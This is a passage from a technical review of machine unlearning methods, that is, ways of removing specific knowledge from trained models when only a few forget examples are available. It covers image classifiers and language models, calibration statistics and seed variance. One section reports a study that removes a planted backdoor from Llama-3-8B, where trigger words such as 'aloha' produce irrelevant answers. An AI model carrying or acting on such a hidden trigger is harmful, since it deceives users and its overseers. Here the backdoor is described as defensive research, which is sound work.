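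Bushipaka and colleagues compared this one-to-one pairing with cyclic sampling, which repeats the forget examples until the method has gone through the entire retain set. With 98 forget and 1,801 retain examples, they found that one-to-one pairing was inefficient and gave poor results. But with their batch size of eight and four epochs, cyclic sampling gives 904 updates, compared with 52 for one-to-one pairing, so some of the difference may come from training for 17 times as many updates.

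### From 80 examples to ten

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) varied the size of the forget set in *RapidUn*. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on a set of instructions and answers in which about 10% of the examples were poisoned. Each poisoned instruction contained a trigger, such as the word "aloha", and its answer was irrelevant science fiction. The resulting model gave science-fiction answers to 84% of test prompts that contained a trigger, compared with 5% for a model retrained on clean data.

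The goal was to remove the behaviour created by all 799 poisoned examples, using between 10 and 80 of them plus 120 clean examples to retain. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that still produced science fiction, averaged over three seeds, and the spread between seeds. "Gradient ascent" here includes ordinary training on the retain set.

| Forget examples | Gradient ascent | LoReUn | RapidUn |
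|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.08 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.26 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.01 |
| 80 | 0.19 ± 0.02 | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |

Every method removed less of the behaviour when given fewer examples, and none came close to the retrained model. But the decline was gradual. Gradient ascent still removed more than half of the behaviour with only ten examples, about 1% of the poisoned data.

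No method caused the model to collapse. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed between 44.7 and 45.5 on clean examples for every method and size, below the poisoned model's 50.5. Several precautions may have helped prevent collapse. The methods trained on retained examples, capped the size of each gradient and changed only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. Zhao, Lin and Zhao also monitored clean perplexity during training to help choose which checkpoint to keep. Adapters restrict the directions in which a model can change, but not how far it can change. The results don't show how much the adapters helped, because no method in the sweep trained the full model.

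The spread of gradient ascent's results falls from 0.06 to 0.02 as the forget set grows eightfold, close to the 1/√n prediction. However, three seeds are too few to establish such a difference.

The results show little sign that the methods learned only the particular triggers in their examples. On held-out variants of the triggers, gradient ascent with ten examples reduced the poisoned model's rate from 0.46 to 0.20. That left 43% of the original rate, compared with 46% for the familiar triggers.

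The amount of training may have varied less than the number of examples. Zhao, Lin and Zhao trained for two epochs with a batch size of one, drawing three retain examples for every forget example, with repetition. If an epoch contained as many draws as there were examples in the two sets together, the methods made about 65 forget updates with ten forget examples and 100 with 80. Each example was then used six or seven times in the smaller set and about once in the larger one. If so, the number of forget updates was closer to constant than to proportional to the size of the forget set, and most of the decline comes from having fewer distinct examples.

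Zhao, Lin and Zhao kept the forgetting strength constant across forget-set sizes in their main sweep, and a higher strength might have recovered some of the loss. When they quadrupled it at 40 examples, RapidUn's rate fell from 0.15 to 0.12, while clean perplexity rose from 44.6 to 46.8.

### Giving some examples more weight

LoReUn and RapidUn both weight the forget examples unequally. LoReUn bases the weights on each example's current loss. For every pair of examples in the forget and retain sets, RapidUn estimates influence, meaning how much training on one would affect the model's behaviour on the other. It uses these estimates to decide which forget examples to unlearn most strongly and which retain examples to protect most.

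An influence estimate from ten examples can be noisy, so RapidUn limits its effect. It scales the influence scores by their median and typical deviation, which a single outlier has little effect on, and clips the weights so that the largest is at most 15 times the smallest. The weights on each set average one, so they shift emphasis between examples without increasing the total weight.

RapidUn needed roughly a quarter as many examples as gradient ascent to perform as well. It did as well with 20 examples as gradient ascent did with 80, and about as well with ten as gradient ascent did with 40.

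Weights based only on loss may achieve most of the gain from influence-based weights. With 40 forget examples, equal weights left a trigger rate of 0.253 and random weights 0.258. Influence-based weights lowered the rate to 0.154. When Zhao, Lin and Zhao based the weights only on loss and kept the rest of RapidUn's procedure, the rate was 0.168. The loss scores took less than a third as much computation as the influence scores.

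RapidUn's weighting also helped when forget and retain examples were alike. When Zhao, Lin and Zhao chose the retain examples most similar to the forget set instead of the least similar, gradient ascent's rate rose from 0.237 to 0.338 and its clean perplexity from 45.2 to 48.5. RapidUn's rate rose only from 0.148 to 0.174, and its perplexity from 44.4 to 45.1. An unlucky choice of retain examples can therefore hurt gradient ascent as much as halving the forget set.

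### Replacing the books with 132 questions

Yang and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-3.2-3B, first with the full text of the books and then with 132 question-answer pairs. The pairs have about 30 tokens each, or about 4,000 in total, which is roughly the length of two of the segments they had split the books into. NPO and its variant SimNPO removed much less of this knowledge with the pairs than with the books.

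When the forget set was large (the full books) and there was no retain set, gradient ascent reduced the model's Harry Potter score from 39.99 to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 60.45% to 24.87%, which is chance level. More text means more updates, so with the same settings, plain ascent can forget too little when the set is small and severely damage the model's general abilities when it is large.

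NPO's weak forgetting on the 132 questions depended heavily on its settings. The table shows some of the combinations Yang and colleagues tried, with scores on a subset of the Harry Potter test questions and on knowledge the model should keep.

| Learning rate | Epochs | β | Harry Potter score | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 40.59 | 82.37 |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 0.1 | 42.58 | 73.77 |
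| 0.000005 | 5 | 0.5 | 42.08 | 67.33 |
| 0.000005 | 5 | 0.2 | 41.42 | 55.18 |
| 0.000005 | 5 | 0.1 | 14.70 | 44.87 |
| 0.000005 | 5 | 0.05 | 10.56 | 46.20 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.1 | 3.63 | 13.20 |

Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 took NPO from no forgetting to strong forgetting. This fits the formula for w, which makes the updates fade much earlier at the higher β. But no setting in the table removed the Harry Potter knowledge and kept the rest. At β = 0.2, the model lost a third of its retained-knowledge score and forgot none of the Harry Potter knowledge. So stopping too early was only part of NPO's problem with a small forget set, since pushing harder also made the model forget other things.

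CALIBURN changes the loss in two ways. It treats each token separately, so that common words and names no longer share a single weight, and it replaces the comparison with the original model by a comparison with the model's own current confidence. If the model gives a token probability p, the weight on that token's gradient-ascent update is

β × p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

For the question-and-answer data, Yang and colleagues set β to 1, which reduces this weight to p. Training then lowers each token's probability rather than its logarithm, so tokens the model still predicts confidently get a large weight and those it has already suppressed get almost none.

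With the 132 questions and no retain set, CALIBURN reduced the Harry Potter score from 39.99 to 0.74, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 60.45% to 59.10%. The Harry Potter score was 21.16 when Yang and colleagues restored the comparison with the original model, and 35.04 when they restored the single weight for the whole answer. Weighting tokens separately therefore seems to matter more than comparing the model with itself.

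CALIBURN also used twice the learning rate and twice as many epochs as the NPO baseline. This doesn't explain its advantage, since NPO with the same settings (the last row of the table) forgot Harry Potter but kept less than a sixth of its retained-knowledge score.

CALIBURN performed better with the small dataset than with the books. After training on the full text of the books, it had a Harry Potter score of 2.29 and an MMLU accuracy of 52.17%. The questions in the small dataset probably worked better because they matched the format of the test, and well-chosen examples can sometimes replace a much larger set.

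Yang and colleagues also tested CALIBURN on TOFU's smallest forget set of 40 examples, this time with retain data. A statistical test could not distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one, but it could distinguish them with 200 and 400 examples. WGA, an older method that also weights tokens by their probability, passed at both 40 and 200 examples and preserved more of the model's general performance. That supports weighting individual tokens, though not CALIBURN's formula for doing so. Passing is also easier with 40 examples because a test on so few has less power to detect a difference.

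### When the model barely moves

In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested methods for making image classifiers forget 100 images from a single class. They compared the results with a model retrained on all the data except those images. Gradient ascent ended 23.33 percentage points from the retrained model's forget accuracy, and SalUn ended 12.08 points away. Gradient ascent kept a high retain accuracy, which indicates that it hardly changed the model. SSD ended 68.67 points away, a gap more typical of the collapse seen with dampening.

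Newatia and colleagues attribute the weak forgetting to having too few examples to produce a strong enough gradient. This is plausible if the method sums the examples' errors or makes only a few updates, but less plausible if it averages the errors. Averaging over fewer examples cancels less noise, as with SSD's batches, so the average gradient tends to be larger, with more of it in irrelevant directions. The model's confidence may matter more than the number of examples, because the gradient used in gradient ascent is close to zero on images that the model fits almost perfectly, whatever the size of the forget set.

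Their other results support this. When they removed a random 10% of CIFAR-100, or 5,000 images, gradient ascent was still 18.77 points from the retrained model. When forgetting the 100 images, CF-k, a baseline that retrains only the last few layers using only the retain set, had a gap of 21.84 points. CF-k never computes a gradient on the forget set, so a weak forget gradient can't explain its gap.

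Forgetting was similarly weak in a language-model test. On TOFU's 40-example forget set, Newatia and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.0068 for gradient ascent, compared with 0.0030 for the unedited model. Forget quality is the p-value of a test comparing the model with a retrained one, and values above 0.05 count as success. NPO with retain data reached 0.58 but lowered the model's general utility score by 0.14.

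RELOAD, the paper's own method, depends less on repeated updates from the forget set. It calculates the forget set's gradient by subtracting the retain set's gradient from one saved at the end of the original training. It takes a single ascent step in that direction and resets the weights estimated to be most specific to the forgotten data. It then trains on the retain set until the model recovers, so most of the training uses plentiful data. RELOAD's forget accuracy on the 100 images was within 3.44 points of the retrained model's, and its forget quality on the 40 TOFU examples was 0.40.

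RELOAD also worked when only some of the data to be forgotten was identified. Newatia and colleagues poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images and varied the share identified to each method. RELOAD restored high accuracy on the poisoned images at every share tested, down to 10%, while other methods often struggled when only a few were identified. For image classifiers, however, RELOAD needs the retain set and a saved gradient, which a developer with only five photographs and a downloaded model would not have.

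### Stopping each example separately

Yu and colleagues propose FaLW to address over-forgetting. During training, FaLW compares the probability the model gives each forget example with the probabilities it gives unseen images of the same class. If the forget example's probability is unusually high, FaLW increases the example's weight, up to about double. If the probability is unusually low, the weight falls towards zero and the model stops forgetting that example.

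They developed this for forget sets that contain many images of some classes and few of others. In these tests, SalUn forgot too little of the common classes and too much of the rare ones, which seems to contradict the finding that methods forget less when they have fewer examples. The results probably differ because having few examples of one class in a large forget set is a different problem from having a small forget set. Most of that class's images stay in the retain set, so the retrained model used as the reference still recognises the class well, but the unlearning method makes as many updates as the whole forget set requires.

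FaLW came closer to retraining than SalUn did. When forgetting 30% of CIFAR-100 with the classes evenly represented, FaLW had an average gap from retraining of 0.68 points across four measures, compared with 1.55 for SalUn. Yu and colleagues used forget sets of 10% to 50% of the training data, so these results don't show whether the rule works with a handful of examples. In principle it could, because each forget example has its own stopping point. But FaLW estimates the normal range for each class from a validation set, which must contain enough unseen images of that class.

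## What goes wrong when a method's statistics come from a small calibration set?

Methods that estimate statistics and then apply them usually measure only once, rather than at every update as gradient-based methods do, so an error in that measurement directly affects the result.

### What five photographs leave unmeasured

Many of these methods start from a covariance matrix, which is the average of hhᵀ over the calibration examples, where h is the vector of d activations an image produces at some layer. The matrix gives the average squared activation, here called the variance, along every direction in the d-dimensional space.

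Each example contributes only the direction of its own h, so n examples span at most n directions. The last layer of ResNet-18 has 512 activations, so five cat photographs leave at least 507 directions with an estimated variance of exactly zero, whatever the true values are. The other five directions look far too important because the estimate assigns all the variance to them. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the total would be 512. The estimate would have the same total on average, but divided among five directions, or about 102 each.

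Methods that need the inverse of the matrix cannot compute it if any direction has zero estimated variance. With slightly more than d examples, the inverse exists but is unreliable, because the smallest estimated variances are still much too small, which makes their inverses much too large.

Some methods get many vectors from each example, such as one per image patch or one per word. These vectors cover more directions, but neighbouring patches of one photograph add much less information than the same number of separate photographs.

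A method that removes the directions used by the forget set will miss part of a large target if it has few forget examples. Having few retain examples can damage the model when a method relies on them to choose which directions to protect, because it will protect too few.

*Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses protection of this second kind. The method runs 256 images from each class through the network and finds the main directions of its activations at each layer. To forget a class, it merges the directions of the other classes into a subspace S, keeping enough of them to account for more than 97% of the total. It then multiplies every update by I − SSᵀ, which removes the update's component in S.

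With only five images from each of nine retained classes, and one 512-dimensional vector per image, S would have at most 45 dimensions. At least 467 others would be open to editing, including many that the retained classes use. The 97% rule wouldn't reveal the problem, because it counts only the variation present in the sample.

### How sampling error rotates a subspace

Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, use covariance matrices to decide where unlearning should start. Their method, RILA, sets the initial values of LoRA adapters. It looks for directions that are strong on the forget set and weak on the retain set by calculating

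Cov_Δ = (1 − β) × Cov_forget − β × Cov_retain

where β sets the balance between the two. RILA takes the r eigenvectors of Cov_Δ with the largest eigenvalues, builds the adapter from them, and then trains it. Xiao and colleagues usually set r to 32.

A very small forget set is not enough to identify 32 meaningful directions. Cov_Δ has at most as many positive eigenvalues as there are forget vectors, so with ten vectors, at least 22 of the 32 chosen directions have eigenvalues of zero or below, and the sample gives no evidence that these directions matter more to the forget set than to the retain set.

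For larger samples, Xiao and colleagues prove a bound on the error. If N examples are independent and no activation vector is longer than M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

covariance error ≤ 4M² log(2d/δ) / (3N) + M² √(2 log(2d/δ) / N)

The covariance error here is the largest error in the variance along any direction. When N is large, it falls in proportion to 1/√N. The table gives the bound for δ = 5% and d = 4,096, a typical width for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

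| Examples | Bound on the covariance error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.15 M² |
| 100 | 0.65 M² |
| 1,000 | 0.17 M² |
| 10,000 | 0.05 M² |

Neither the true nor the estimated variance can exceed M², so their difference can't either. With fewer than about 50 examples, the theorem's bound on that difference is above M², so it gives no information. Ten examples might still produce a good estimate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

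RILA uses the eigenvectors, not the covariance itself, and their error also depends on the gap between eigenvalues. Xiao and colleagues show that the angle between the estimated subspace and the true one is on the order of

covariance error / (λ_r − λ_(r+1))

where λ_r is the smallest eigenvalue that RILA keeps and λ_(r+1) the largest that it discards. The result holds when the gap between them is larger than the bound on the error in Cov_Δ.

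If two directions have true variances of 1.00 and 0.90, and sampling error adds a false covariance of 0.01 between them, the leading eigenvector rotates by 5.7 degrees. If the second variance were 0.95 instead, the gap would be half as large, and the same sampling error from the same number of examples would rotate the eigenvector by 10.9 degrees. Because the covariance error falls with 1/√N, the developer would need about four times as many examples to make up for the smaller gap.

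The gap is likely to be small when the network represents the forget and retain examples in similar ways. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, fitted a subspace to the features of the retained images and measured how well it reproduced the features of a forgotten class. In the original model, the subspace reproduced both sets of features about equally well. The two sets separated clearly only in a retrained model, and the separation was weaker when the forget set consisted of individual images instead of a whole class. If the forget set is a photographer's five cat pictures, it may therefore be harder to isolate this way than cats in general.

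Plentiful retain data doesn't solve the problem, because the error in Cov_Δ is at most (1 − β) times the forget-side error plus β times the retain-side error. With ten forget examples, the first term remains large. Raising β shrinks that term but also weakens forgetting. In a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, Xiao and colleagues reduced the model's score from 44.5% to 30.1% with β = 0.3, but only to 40.6% with β = 0.9.

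The theorem assumes independent examples, but ten pictures from one photographer's album are not independent draws from all cat pictures. The theorem also gives only a mathematical limit on the error, and Xiao and colleagues did not run experiments that varied the number of calibration examples. They did not report how many they used, although they acknowledge that an unrepresentative sample could make the method less effective.

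### When fewer examples leave more room

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, use a projection that becomes less restrictive as the number of examples falls. Their method makes a language model forget specific facts by editing a few of its layers. In each of these layers, a weight matrix W converts an input vector k, called a key, into an output m = Wk. The method runs the n facts through the model, collects their outputs, and finds an orthonormal basis V for the space they span. It then forms the projector

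P = I − VVᵀ

and replaces W with PDW. The edited layer can't produce any output along the directions in V, whatever D is. The method calculates D in a single step, so that the forgotten facts lead towards an end-of-text signal while 100,000 general text entries keep outputs close to their original ones.

Since n facts span at most n directions, P keeps at least d − n dimensions. Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 dimensions, so 50 facts remove at most 1.6% of them, whereas 1,000 facts could remove about a third. P applies to every input, so the removed directions are also unavailable for unrelated knowledge. Fewer examples therefore leave more dimensions for the edit, and in Lin and colleagues' tests, accuracy on neighbouring facts generally fell as the number of forgotten facts rose.

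ZeroUnlearn avoids the sampling problem because its n facts are the whole target, so the space they span doesn't have to be estimated from a sample. It does have to estimate the general knowledge to preserve, and it uses the 100,000 text entries for that. If the 50 facts were only a sample of the model's knowledge about a person, P would have the same number of dimensions but could miss the rest of that knowledge.

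An edit can also fail even when there is room for it. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen-3-4B on ten random draws of 50 facts. The average probability of the original answer fell from 14.4% to zero on one set of factual statements, but only from 30.6% to 25.4% on a question-answering set.

For larger numbers of facts, they use another version that adds a matrix to W, restricted to directions that the general text doesn't use. This version depends on the retain sample in the same way as Chen and colleagues' method, because too small a sample would make too many directions look unused.

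### A stopping threshold from 19 prompts

A calibration set can also determine a single number. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that filters a model's answers and leaves its weights unchanged. The model answers a prompt, and a second model, the verifier, scores how well the answer avoids the forbidden information. If the score is too low, the first model tries again with the verifier's feedback. If no answer passes within T attempts, the system returns the best one.

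The calibration set determines T. For each of m calibration prompts, the developer counts the attempts needed to get an acceptable answer and sorts the counts from lowest to highest. To allow an error rate of α, the developer sets T to the count in position

k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, then on average at least a fraction 1 − α of them will get an acceptable answer within T attempts.

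This rule has a minimum sample size. Position k exists only if k is no larger than m, which requires

m ≥ 1/α − 1

A 5% error rate needs at least 19 prompts. With 18, k is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 counts. With 19, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold depends on the hardest prompt alone. A 10% error rate needs at least nine prompts, and a 1% error rate needs at least 99.

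The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The success rate on new prompts, called the realised coverage, can be higher or lower for any particular set. With 19 prompts, T is the largest of 19 counts. If no counts were tied, the chance that all 19 prompts came from the easiest 90% would be 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. So about one calibration set in seven would give a realised coverage below 90%, although the target is 95%.

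In general, coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and m + 1 − k. For a 95% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is 4.8 percentage points with 19 prompts and 1.5 with 199. Attempt counts are whole numbers, so they often tie, and ties can only raise the coverage.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage and used a tenth of each dataset for calibration. Across 14 combinations of dataset and model, actual coverage ranged from 80.7% to 96.4%. The lowest value came from a set of 408 chemistry questions, which would leave about 41 for calibration. With that many questions, the expected standard deviation of coverage is 4.5 points, so 80.7% is about two standard deviations below the target.

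Their own test of calibration size is more encouraging. On questions about 100 well-known people, the threshold, averaged over 20 runs at each size, was close to the true value of 4 whenever they used more than 10% of the data. If that means 10% of the 476 questions about those people, it is about 48 prompts.

This is evidence that the method is robust, but only in an easy case. An average of 4 could come from individual runs of 3 and 5, and the spread isn't reported. In the main experiments, which used other models, thresholds ranged from 13 to 100. Higher thresholds are probably harder to estimate because they depend on a few prompts that need many attempts.

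A threshold that is too low lets more forbidden information through, while one that is too high mainly adds computing time. Neither error can damage the model, because its weights never change. The guarantee also covers only what the verifier accepts. If the verifier is wrong about a share ε of answers, the guaranteed rate falls to 1 − α − ε.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also describe a stricter procedure, which ensures with high probability that the developer's particular calibration set is adequate, but it needs far more data. With their example test, a developer who wants 95% confidence of at least 95% coverage needs about 600 prompts even if all of them succeed, while an exact binomial test would need 59.

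### Estimating the retain side without retain data

Some developers no longer have any of the data they want to preserve. Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, assume that the developer has only the trained model and the examples to forget. For a linear classifier, one step can approximate retraining:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the forget-set loss, and H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the retain-set loss. H measures how sharply the retain loss curves in each direction, and its inverse makes the step smaller in directions where a change would increase that loss more.

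To estimate H, Ahmed and colleagues change the weights slightly at random, many times, and look for the matrix that best explains how the loss changes. They can't measure the change in the retain loss, so they substitute the change in the forget loss. They show that the error in H is at most

2ε√d / (d + 2)

where ε is the largest difference between the two loss changes.

The bound is only useful if ε is small, which depends on how well the forget set represents the retain set. Ahmed and colleagues argue that both loss changes approach zero as the perturbations shrink. But H is estimated from the size of those changes, so the difference between them must also be small relative to their size. For the quadratic loss in their main experiments, the algebra shows that with enough perturbations the estimate converges to the Hessian of the forget set itself.

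This works if the two sets are alike. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the forget set was a random 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images from all ten classes. Five cat photographs would be a much worse substitute because they would cover only one of the ten classes and, apart from any regularisation, would provide curvature in at most five directions.

Accuracy also depends on the number of perturbations. With 250, it was 15 to 16 points below that of a retrained model. The gap fell to 2 to 4 points with 500 and to 0 or 1 with 1,000. Extra perturbations take computing time but add no data, so they reduce the random error in the fit without making the forget set more representative.

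Smaller forget sets gave better results in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments. The gap was zero when they removed 5% of the data, but 14 to 15 points when they removed 15%. Removing more data requires a larger change to the weights, which a single step approximates less well. However, even 5% is 2,500 images, so this doesn't show that the method works with a handful of images. Ahmed and colleagues also report only one result per setting, with no spread across seeds.

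### Filling in the missing directions

Shrinkage is a standard statistical remedy for a covariance matrix with too few examples. It replaces the estimate with

(1 − ρ) × estimate + ρ × v × I

where v is the average estimated variance across all directions and ρ is between 0 and 1. In the example with five photographs and a true variance of 1 everywhere, the estimates were about 102 in five directions and zero in the other 507. With ρ = 0.9, they become about 11 and 0.9. The matrix now has an inverse, and its values are much closer to the truth.

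The drawback of shrinkage is bias. It works so well here because the true variances are all equal, which is the assumption behind it. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and strong shrinkage hides those differences.

A ridge term is similar, but it adds a fixed amount to the variance in every direction without scaling down the estimate. If a direction has an estimated variance of 0.001, its inverse is 1,000, and a ridge of 0.1 reduces that to about 10. This prevents extreme edits but also weakens justified ones. ZeroUnlearn's formula includes a ridge term, which matters most in directions barely represented in the forgotten facts and the 100,000 text entries.

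In Ahmed and colleagues' method, the ridge comes from the penalty on large weights in the original training. Raising this penalty from zero to 0.001 reduced the method's gap with retraining from 2–4 points to at most 1 point. But the penalty also affects the original classifier, so the developer has to choose it before any deletion request arrives.

Neither adding a ridge nor shrinking towards the covariance of a larger dataset recovers the directions that the sample missed. A ridge adds the same amount to every direction and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so adding one to RILA's Cov_Δ would not change which directions it selects. Shrinkage would change the eigenvectors, but it would also pull the estimate for cats towards features that all the classes share.

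Statistics saved from the full training set can help more. SSD already uses them for its overall importances. Fang and colleagues run every training image through the network once and store its features, then calculate one covariance matrix for the forget set and one for the retain set. They use these to learn a projection that keeps as much of the retain features and as little of the forget features as possible, and insert it before the classifier's final layer.

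This requires access to all the training data at least once. For CIFAR-10 and a 512-dimensional layer, the stored features take up about 100 megabytes. They also come from individual people's records in many applications, so the developer may have to delete some of them when a person asks for erasure. A single covariance matrix for the whole training set takes only about 1 megabyte and holds no separate entry for each person. The developer can recover the retain covariance from it by subtraction:

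(N − n) × Cov_retain = N × Cov_all − n × Cov_forget

where n of the N training examples are in the forget set.

If the five photographs are the whole target, subtracting them gives the exact retain covariance, even though the forget set is tiny. If the target is every cat, subtracting them leaves the other 4,995 cat photographs in the retain covariance, and a method that uses this covariance will protect the features it should remove. Storing a separate covariance matrix for each class would avoid this problem, but only when the target matches a class the developer labelled in advance.

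## How much do results vary with the seed and with the choice of forget examples?

A single unlearning run on five cat photographs can't show whether five different photographs, or another trained copy of the classifier, would give the same result. Muizz and colleagues ran each method once per class and set size, and Zhao, Lin and Zhao used three seeds. More runs help only if they vary whatever causes the differences, such as the choice of photographs or the trained copy.

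### Training seeds and unlearning seeds

Lanyon and colleagues split the variance of a result, such as forget accuracy, into two parts:

total variance = V_train + V_unlearn

V_unlearn is the variance between unlearning runs that start from the same trained model, averaged over models. V_train is the variance between models trained with different seeds, after averaging out the unlearning runs on each one. If an experiment trains I models and runs the unlearning method J times on each, the variance of the overall average is

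(V_train + V_unlearn / J) / I

Raising J shrinks only the V_unlearn term, because all the runs on one model share whatever is unusual about that model, and averaging them can't remove it.

For UNSIR, which damages the model's knowledge of a class and then repairs the rest, Lanyon and colleagues estimated V_train for forget accuracy at 38.6 and V_unlearn at 22.9, in squared percentage points. One run on one model therefore has a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Averaging ten runs on the same model reduces this only to 6.4, and no number of runs can bring it below 6.2. Averaging one run on each of ten models reduces it to 2.5.

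Researchers commonly run several unlearning seeds on one trained model. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), for example, reports small spreads over three unlearning seeds on each of two language models, and concludes that the behaviour is a property of the method. The seeds changed the unlearning and the evaluation but not the trained models, so the result applies only to those two models. That may be enough for a developer who has only one model to edit, but it is weak evidence of how the method would perform on another.

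### What 75 trained models showed

*Deep Unlearn* (2024) compared unlearning methods across ten training seeds with a fixed forget set. Lanyon and colleagues later trained ResNet-18 with 75 training seeds and ran each method with ten unlearning seeds per model. They removed five whole classes from CIFAR-20 and five from CIFAR-100. The table shows the average variances.

| Method | Forget accuracy: V_train | Forget accuracy: V_unlearn | Retain accuracy: V_train | Retain accuracy: V_unlearn |
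|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, corrected code | 455.22 | 0.00 | 92.96 | 0.00 |
| SSD, original code | 0.12 | 0.03 | 120.01 | 40.39 |
| UNSIR | 38.55 | 22.85 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Random labelling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Corrected SSD, which squares each image's gradient separately, has a variance of 455, or a standard deviation of about 21 points. But the method is deterministic, so ten runs on one model would give identical results and make it look perfectly stable.

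A standard deviation of 21 points could come from a few large failures rather than from most models being about 21 points from the average. For example, a method that removed the class from 94% of models and left forget accuracy at 90% in the other 6% would have almost exactly this standard deviation. This is only an illustration, because Lanyon and colleagues don't report the individual results, but it fits SSD's tendency to either succeed or fail outright. The variance also differed greatly between classes.

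Part of the 455 may come from reusing the original code's α. That value may be close to the point where SSD stops forgetting a class, so small differences between models could determine whether the class is forgotten. With the original code and the same α, forget accuracy hardly varied, but retain accuracy varied by about 13 points.

Random labelling looks stable partly because of the task. When a whole class is removed, the correct forget accuracy is zero, and every run that reaches zero looks identical. Lanyon and colleagues also removed one of the 100 original CIFAR-100 classes from classifiers trained to predict only the 20 broader groups. A retrained model can still put many of the forgotten images in the right group, so forget accuracy has room to vary. Random labelling's variance rose to 7.2 across training seeds and 43.4 across unlearning seeds, so the unlearning seed mattered more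 here. The total standard deviation was about 7 points.

None of these experiments varied the size of the forget set. The methods received every example they were supposed to forget, so the results show that a method can be unstable across models without any shortage of examples.

In one test on language models, Lanyon and colleagues used TOFU's 40-example forget set and five training seeds. Gradient ascent's results covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes for both forgetting and general utility. The test had no larger forget set for comparison, so it can't show whether the small forget set caused this spread.

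Such differences arise partly because unlearning amplifies small differences between models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated an unlearning experiment on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B with four seeds. The confidence intervals for the target's likelihood were narrow for the first few steps and then steadily widened. Gradient ascent would tend to behave this way because its updates on an example grow larger as the model forgets it, so a small early lead in forgetting widens.

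### How many training seeds are enough?

Lanyon and colleagues also calculate how many training seeds an experiment needs for a 95% confidence interval of width W:

I = (3.92 / W)² × (V_train + V_unlearn / J)

To get an interval of one point either side of the average forget accuracy in the whole-class tests, corrected SSD would need 1,749 trained models. Training them would take about 27 days on one GPU, based on the average training time in the experiments. For the same interval, UNSIR would need 184 models with three unlearning runs on each, and random labelling would need one model with two runs.

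Telling a collapse from a success requires much less precision. Even for corrected SSD, 18 models would be enough for an interval 20 points wide. But the formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when most results are near 0% or 100%.

Since unlearning usually takes less time than training, it can pay to run the method more than once on each model. For a fixed amount of computing time, the best number of runs per model is

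J = √[(V_unlearn / V_train) × (training time / unlearning time)]

rounded up, where unlearning time includes the evaluation. In these experiments J averaged between one and five. For a deterministic method it is always one.

### Ten seeds on 18 photographs

Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, tested much smaller forget sets. They trained face classifiers on photographs of 105 celebrities and used several methods to remove either all the photographs of one person or a random 0.1% of the training set (18 images). The table shows the unlearned model's accuracy minus the retrained model's, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over ten seeds.

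| Network and method | Forget accuracy, one person | Retain accuracy, one person | Forget accuracy, 18 images | Retain accuracy, 18 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random labelling | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.58 ± 0.12 | −48.89 ± 34.03 | −4.59 ± 20.12 |
| ResNet-18, SSD | 1.97 ± 6.22 | −9.14 ± 7.43 | −75.00 ± 19.47 | −79.97 ± 23.79 |
| ViT-B/16, random labelling | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | −76.67 ± 11.94 | 1.33 ± 0.12 |
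| ViT-B/16, SSD | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −2.40 ± 0.99 | −55.00 ± 37.99 | −54.09 ± 45.60 |

With 18 images, SSD on ViT-B/16 had an average retain accuracy of 44% with a standard deviation of 46 points. Accuracy lies between 0% and 100%, so a spread this large means that some models kept nearly all their retain accuracy and others lost nearly all of it. Random labelling on ResNet-18 had a retain accuracy of 93.10% ± 20.16, which is consistent with nine runs near 99% and one near 36%. In both cases, the average is not typical of most runs.

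Measurement noise is too small to explain the largest spreads. Each of the 18 images changes forget accuracy by 5.6 points, but the retrained models' forget accuracy had standard deviations of only 8.47 points on ResNet-18 and 5.74 on ViT-B/16.

It is harder to say what did cause them, because each new seed changed at once the initial weights, the order of the training data, the choice of the 18 images and the random steps inside the unlearning method. Andreou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these four sources in their results, although their software allows separate seeds.

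The two tasks also differ in more than size, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. The retrained models still recognised about 90% of the 18 images but none of the removed people, so successful unlearning meant a different result in each task. When removing people, Andreou and colleagues also averaged the results for five people for each seed before calculating the spread, which hides some of the variation. The 18 images were everything to be forgotten in their task, so the results don't show how much variation would come from using five photographs of a person as a sample of everything the model knows about them.

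### Does the spread fall as the forget set grows?

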